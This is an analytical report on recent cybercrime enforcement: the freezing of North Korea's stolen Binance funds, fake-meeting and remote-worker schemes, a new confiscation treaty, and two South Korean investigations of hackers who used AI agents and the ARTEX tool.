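By 12 November companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, and courts had authorised the Justice Department to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the laundering continued. The analysis company Elliptic saw the launderers create worthless tokens and trade them against the stolen coins on exchanges with no central operator, so the stolen money ended up in new wallets without any direct payment from the old ones.

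On 23 November, prosecutors asked a court to confiscate more than $1.1 billion. As with Chen Zhi's bitcoin, they could do this without a defendant in custody. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the total frozen, seized or returned by then at over $2.9 billion.

That is about 46% of the theft, a large share given that no court can reach the government responsible. Acting quickly seems to have made this possible. The Secret Service says it identified and froze funds within minutes of the hack, and the total grew by only about $200 million between 12 and 23 November. A formal request for legal assistance would have been far too slow.

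But about $3.4 billion was still missing, more than twice the $1.4 billion that hackers stole from the exchange Bybit in 2025, in a theft also attributed to North Korea. Even after losing nearly half of the proceeds, North Korea may have made more from this theft than from any other. That result seems unlikely to persuade its government to stop.

The freezes may also have hurt Chinese money launderers. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, says the TraderTraitor group normally passes stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If North Korea had already received a lump sum, the launderers lost the frozen money and might demand a larger cut next time, which would make future thefts less profitable for North Korea. This is a guess, because outsiders don't know the terms.

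### Fake meetings and fake employees

In the same week in November, the FBI disrupted another North Korean operation, FaceStealer, which had stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers used a stolen account to invite one of its owner's contacts to a video meeting. The contact saw familiar people on the screen but couldn't hear them, and then installed a "fix" for the sound that was malware. The hackers also recorded the new victim's webcam to play to the next one.

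In some cases the hackers used AI to create videos of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business. Most of the videos, though, were real recordings of earlier victims, so the scheme could have worked without AI. The FBI seized cloud servers and more than 900 of these recordings, which the hackers can no longer reuse unless they kept copies elsewhere. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the scheme had played any part in the Binance theft.

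North Korea also earns money by placing its programmers in ordinary remote jobs at foreign companies. A worker, often based in China or Russia, applies under a stolen American identity. The company sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. To the company, the worker appears to be logging in from an American home. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government.

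AI has made this much easier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional histories, pass coding tests and interviews, and then do the job. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea used to need years to train each worker, so if Anthropic is right, the country can now send many more people to interviews. But Anthropic can see only the workers who used its own model, and it didn't estimate how many did.

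Governments can often arrest the people who help the workers, even when the workers themselves are out of reach. Christina Chapman kept dozens of such laptops at her home in Arizona and helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 an American court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold the workers stolen identities and arranged for people in the United States to host their laptops. Polish police arrested him at the request of the United States, Poland extradited him, and he pleaded guilty in November 2025.

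Prosecuting helpers works better against this scheme than against a ransomware gang because someone at a physical address in the victim's country has to receive the laptop, even if AI answers the interview questions. Employers could weaken this safeguard by letting staff use their own computers, or strengthen it by handing over equipment only in person.

### A treaty on criminal money

A court's order to confiscate money normally has no force in another country unless that country agrees to carry it out. In October 2026 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty intended to make such orders easier to enforce abroad. The treaty, a protocol to the Warsaw Convention on money laundering and terrorist financing, covers cryptocurrency as well as ordinary assets.

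The first signatories were the European Union, Britain, Georgia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Monaco, Montenegro and San Marino (Council of Europe, 2026). They still have to ratify it, which could be slow, as it has been for the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention.

If enough countries ratify, the treaty could help with money that passes through a member's banks or exchanges. Stolen cryptocurrency often does, because launderers want to exchange it for money they can spend. The treaty would do nothing about coins in a wallet whose keys are in Pyongyang. It also can't replace the quick, informal contacts used to freeze the Binance funds, but it could help a victim get the money back after a freeze.

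### Could AI undo these measures?

If an AI model can write malware in an afternoon, a gang that loses its software in a police operation might quickly rebuild it. Some evidence supports part of this, since Black Basta's leader turned to ChatGPT to rewrite tools that had been detected.

But gangs recovered quickly before they had AI to help them. The booter that returned after the FBI's 2018 operation came back years before ChatGPT was released, and it needed only a new web address. LockBit put up a new site in five days, with no sign that it used AI. AI can't save a gang much time on work that already took less than a week. No one has shown that StealC's operators used AI to set up new servers after June 2026 either.

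After a takedown, criminals find it hardest to replace trust, customers and a way to spend the money. AI may help them spend the money. The Binance launderers' transactions looked automated, but a program doesn't need AI to split and swap coins thousands of times. Elliptic's account of the worthless tokens doesn't mention AI.

*A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (Palmer, 2026) reports that more than one new ransomware gang now appears every week. AI could be the cause, because it lets less skilled people start a gang. But police operations that break up large gangs would produce the same pattern, because former members may form new ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who runs the new gangs and whether those people worked for the old ones.

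Police can also use AI. In June 2026, it helped investigators disable more than 200 malware servers (Schurter, 2026, *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*). Police can search for a gang's servers again each time the gang recovers, so if the search takes fewer resources, they could strike more often than every five months.

The greater danger may be that AI lets criminals work without the organisations these measures were designed to break. Police hurt LockBit by turning nearly 200 affiliates against it. The person who attacked 105 online retailers in September 2026 seems to have had no affiliates, and his AI agents would keep working if police published his name. He still depends on other people's servers and needs a buyer for the stolen cards. Operation Endgame was designed to target this kind of support, and the people who provide it may be more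 likely than the hackers to live where police can arrest them.

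## What do two AI-assisted hacking cases in South Korea show?

In autumn 2026, South Korean police were investigating two hacking campaigns in which the attackers had reportedly used the same AI tool. Police arrested the alleged leader of the first about four months after a victim complained. In the second, the best lead points to a young person in southern China, and police have not announced an arrest.

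The tool, ARTEX, is an open-source program from China for penetration testing, in which experts attack a company's systems with its permission to find weak points. According to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, ARTEX connects to a language model and can automate searching for flaws and planning a way in. Because anyone can download it, two attackers who use it may have nothing else in common. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it. They include Chinese and North Korean state hackers, and criminals use it too, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*.

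### The Seoul ring

On 26 October 2026 Seoul police announced that they had broken up a seven-person ring that allegedly stole 8.2 million personal and internal records from more than 90 organisations over 13 months (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The victims included hospitals, universities, golf courses and private academies, and some of the academies' records were about children. Three insurance sellers lost 3.22 million records.

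The ring threatened to publish the data and demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 victims. Only one paid, handing over 300,000 won (about $227), according to *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026). Like the person behind the automated ransomware attack that Sysdig reported, the ring was much better at breaking in than at extortion.

### How much faster was the leader with AI?

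The alleged leader, 32, at first used tools that scan websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he began using ARTEX together with an AI coding agent. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, from 31 August to 13 October. That leaves about 30 break-ins for the year before, or one roughly every 12 days. With AI he managed one every 18 hours, about 17 times as fast.

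As far as anyone knows, he didn't speed up by recruiting more people. Police arrested five of his accomplices between July and September, so he was losing help as the pace rose.

He may have picked easier targets, though. According to 박, he became indiscriminate once he relied on AI, which would have let him choose the least protected networks. The victims over the whole 13 months included 21 golf courses and 12 academies. Businesses of the same kind often buy the same booking or enrolment software, so a single flaw may have let him into several. He may also have hurried because police were arresting the people around him.

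The count may exaggerate the change. Recent break-ins leave fresher traces, and AI agents tend to keep logs, so police may have missed a larger share of the early attacks. If they missed half of them, the pace rose about eightfold. AI probably still explains much of the increase, but the 17-fold figure is closer to an upper limit on its effect than a measurement of it.

The leader worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out simulated attacks. Several reports describe him as having no IT background, but that is true only of his education. He studied arts and sports, and told investigators that he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs.

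Seoul police said that AI was lowering the barriers to cybercrime, but this man had three years of paid practice and had already broken into about 30 organisations without relying on AI. His case is good evidence that AI lets a trained attacker do far more, while the case of the amateur in Addis Ababa is better evidence that it helps people with little skill.

### From the accomplices to the leader

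The investigation began in June, when one victim filed a complaint. Police caught five accomplices over the summer. In early October they caught a sixth, a person in their twenties who had allegedly given the ring its instructions over the messaging service Telegram. They then identified the leader from records of the hacking and arrested him on 15 October. Police used their own AI system on an internal network to help analyse the evidence.

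By September the leader could apparently do the break-ins without much help. But he had formed the ring before he had the AI tools, so police could still find its members.

The arrests still came late for most of the victims. All 60 AI-assisted break-ins happened after police opened the case. Four months is quick for a cybercrime investigation, but an attacker who breaks into one organisation every 18 hours can hit about 160 in that time.

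The leader was in custody when prosecutors received his or her case on 23 October. The other six suspects are free while their cases proceed. The charges so far cover only about 900,000 of the 8.2 million records and the 15 companies that have reported an attack. Around 75 other victims had not come forward by late October. Some may fear bad publicity, and others may not have known they had been hacked until police told them.

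### The attacks on financial firms

The second campaign came to light on 30 September (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included four banks, four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. The attackers obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use to prove their identity. Regulators found no sign that the attackers had taken account or card numbers.

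The damage was uneven. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. Regulators had not established whether one group was responsible for all 16 cases.

The attackers may not have needed a very capable tool. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found security failings at 130, including missing updates and no monitoring at night. An AI agent can check hundreds of companies for such gaps in the time a person needs to check a few, so attackers may now quickly find lapses that once went unnoticed for years.

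Police started a preliminary inquiry on 1 October. Five days later they opened a formal investigation with 28 officers, according to 서울신문's *6일 만에야… ‘AI 해킹’ 수사팀 꾸렸다* (2026). By 9 October the team had grown to 43 after adding specialists in digital evidence and international cooperation, and was working with other countries to block the servers behind the attacks (서 (2026), in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*).

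For three weeks it was unclear which agency would handle the case. On 2 October South Korea had opened a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which can take over serious cybercrime cases from the police. On 20 October police said they would notify it of the case. Three days later it declined to take over, partly because the police investigation was well advanced and they were already working with foreign partners, according to 장 (2026), in *‘금융권 해킹’ 도로 경찰로… 수사권 혼선 현실화?*. Police say the uncertainty caused no gap in the investigation. But a foreign government that receives a request for help needs to know which agency will use the evidence, and during those weeks that agency could have changed.

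### A CV and a Telegram name

In a report published on 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike described the attacker as probably a Chinese speaker who was after money. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, says CrowdStrike inferred the language from the choice of ARTEX and from prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are the better evidence, since people in many countries use ARTEX.

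CrowdStrike also found that the attacker had asked Claude Code to write a CV for a security researcher. The details supplied included an age of 26, a degree from South China University of Technology and a home in Maoming, a city in Guangdong province. A few months earlier, the man in Addis Ababa had also made the mistake of revealing personal details.

The CV might be false. The attacker first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, but later gave the age as 26. A teenager might have added seven years to look employable, and might have invented the degree too. The attacker could also have made up the whole person. CrowdStrike presents the identification as an estimate.

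The Telegram account name on the CV is a stronger lead. According to *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서* (서, 2026), the same name turned up in an attack on a Chinese payment platform and in a session used to look for flaws in a Telegram-based marketplace. *AI로 금융권 턴 해커, 스스로 흔적 남겼다* (노, 2026) adds that it appeared among the administrators of a community selling denial-of-service attacks. Someone seems to have used the name for some time and for several purposes, which is harder to fake than a CV. Police would still have to show that this person attacked the banks.

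Internet addresses have helped less, because most of the 28 that police had identified by 8 October only hid the attacker's real location. The main control server was in Hong Kong, with a separate server for the attacks on South Korea, according to 권 (2026), in *금융권 해커, 중국 광둥성 26세 추정…홍콩 서버·딥시크 활용*.

The attacker also split the work among several AI models. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the American model Grok 4.6. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so Anthropic may have no record of these sessions. If the attacker used the companies' own services, South Korea could seek the Grok records through the United States but would need China's help to get the DeepSeek and GLM records. If the attacker ran downloaded copies of open-weight models, no AI company would have the prompts.

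Police were still looking for the attacker in late October. They have not publicly confirmed that CrowdStrike's suspect was the attacker, and no charges have been reported.

### If the suspect is in China

South Korea has better legal links with China than the United States does. South Korea and China have had a mutual legal assistance treaty since 2000 and an extradition treaty since 2002. Both countries punish hacking, so dual criminality should not be a problem.

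However, the extradition treaty is unlikely to bring the suspect to Seoul. It lets each country refuse to extradite its own nationals, and Chinese law requires China to refuse. South Korea could hope for extradition only if the suspect is a foreigner living in China. CrowdStrike's evidence covers language and a possible address, not citizenship, but Chinese citizenship is by far the most likely.

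The two cybercrime conventions add nothing for now. China hasn't joined the Budapest Convention, and the UN Convention isn't in force and hasn't been ratified by China or South Korea. If it were in force and both had ratified it, China would have to consider trying any Chinese suspect it refused to extradite, if South Korea requested a trial.

South Korea can already ask for such a trial, and China would have jurisdiction because the suspect would have acted from its territory. South Korean police could send their evidence under the assistance treaty and ask Chinese police to identify the Telegram account's owner and search the suspect's home. Hong Kong has its own legal system and its own assistance agreement with South Korea, so the request about the control server would go there, not to Beijing.

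Chinese police may have their own reason to arrest this suspect. If CrowdStrike has correctly linked the sessions, the suspect, unlike most Russian hackers, attacked a target at home, a Chinese payment platform. But a trial in China might cover only that attack and leave out the South Korean banks.

China could also reply that an unverified CV does not justify searching a home, which would be reasonable given the evidence made public so far. South Korean police may have more evidence, and they would probably need it before sending a request, because a weak request could warn the suspect without leading to an arrest. Without more evidence, South Korea could only wait for the suspect to travel.

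### How often South Korean police solve hacking cases

Police caught the Seoul leader, who was within their reach, but have not caught the bank attacker, who is across the border. The border surely makes the second case harder, but two cases can't show how much. Police also had four months and six accomplices to work with in the Seoul case. At a comparable point in that investigation, in early August, they had not caught the leader either.

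The Seoul case is also public because police solved it, and they usually don't solve hacking cases. From 2020 to 2025, they cleared 22.8% of about 3,500 cases a year, according to 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026). That is roughly 800 solved and 2,700 unsolved cases a year. The overall rate combines attacks from abroad with those by people in South Korea, so it doesn't show how many unsolved cases involve a foreign haven. Many may involve attackers in South Korea who hid well.

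The true share of hacks that police solve is probably lower, since victims often don't report them. Only about one in six of the Seoul ring's victims had reported an attack. If that rate were typical, police would be solving about 4% of all hacks, though one ring is not enough evidence for a reliable national estimate.

Separate clearance rates for domestic and foreign suspects would show how much protection a border gives, and breaking them down by AI use would show whether that protection is growing. Until police publish such figures, the Seoul arrests are evidence only that an attacker who uses AI agents can still leave accomplices and records that lead to an arrest, at least where police have the power to make one.
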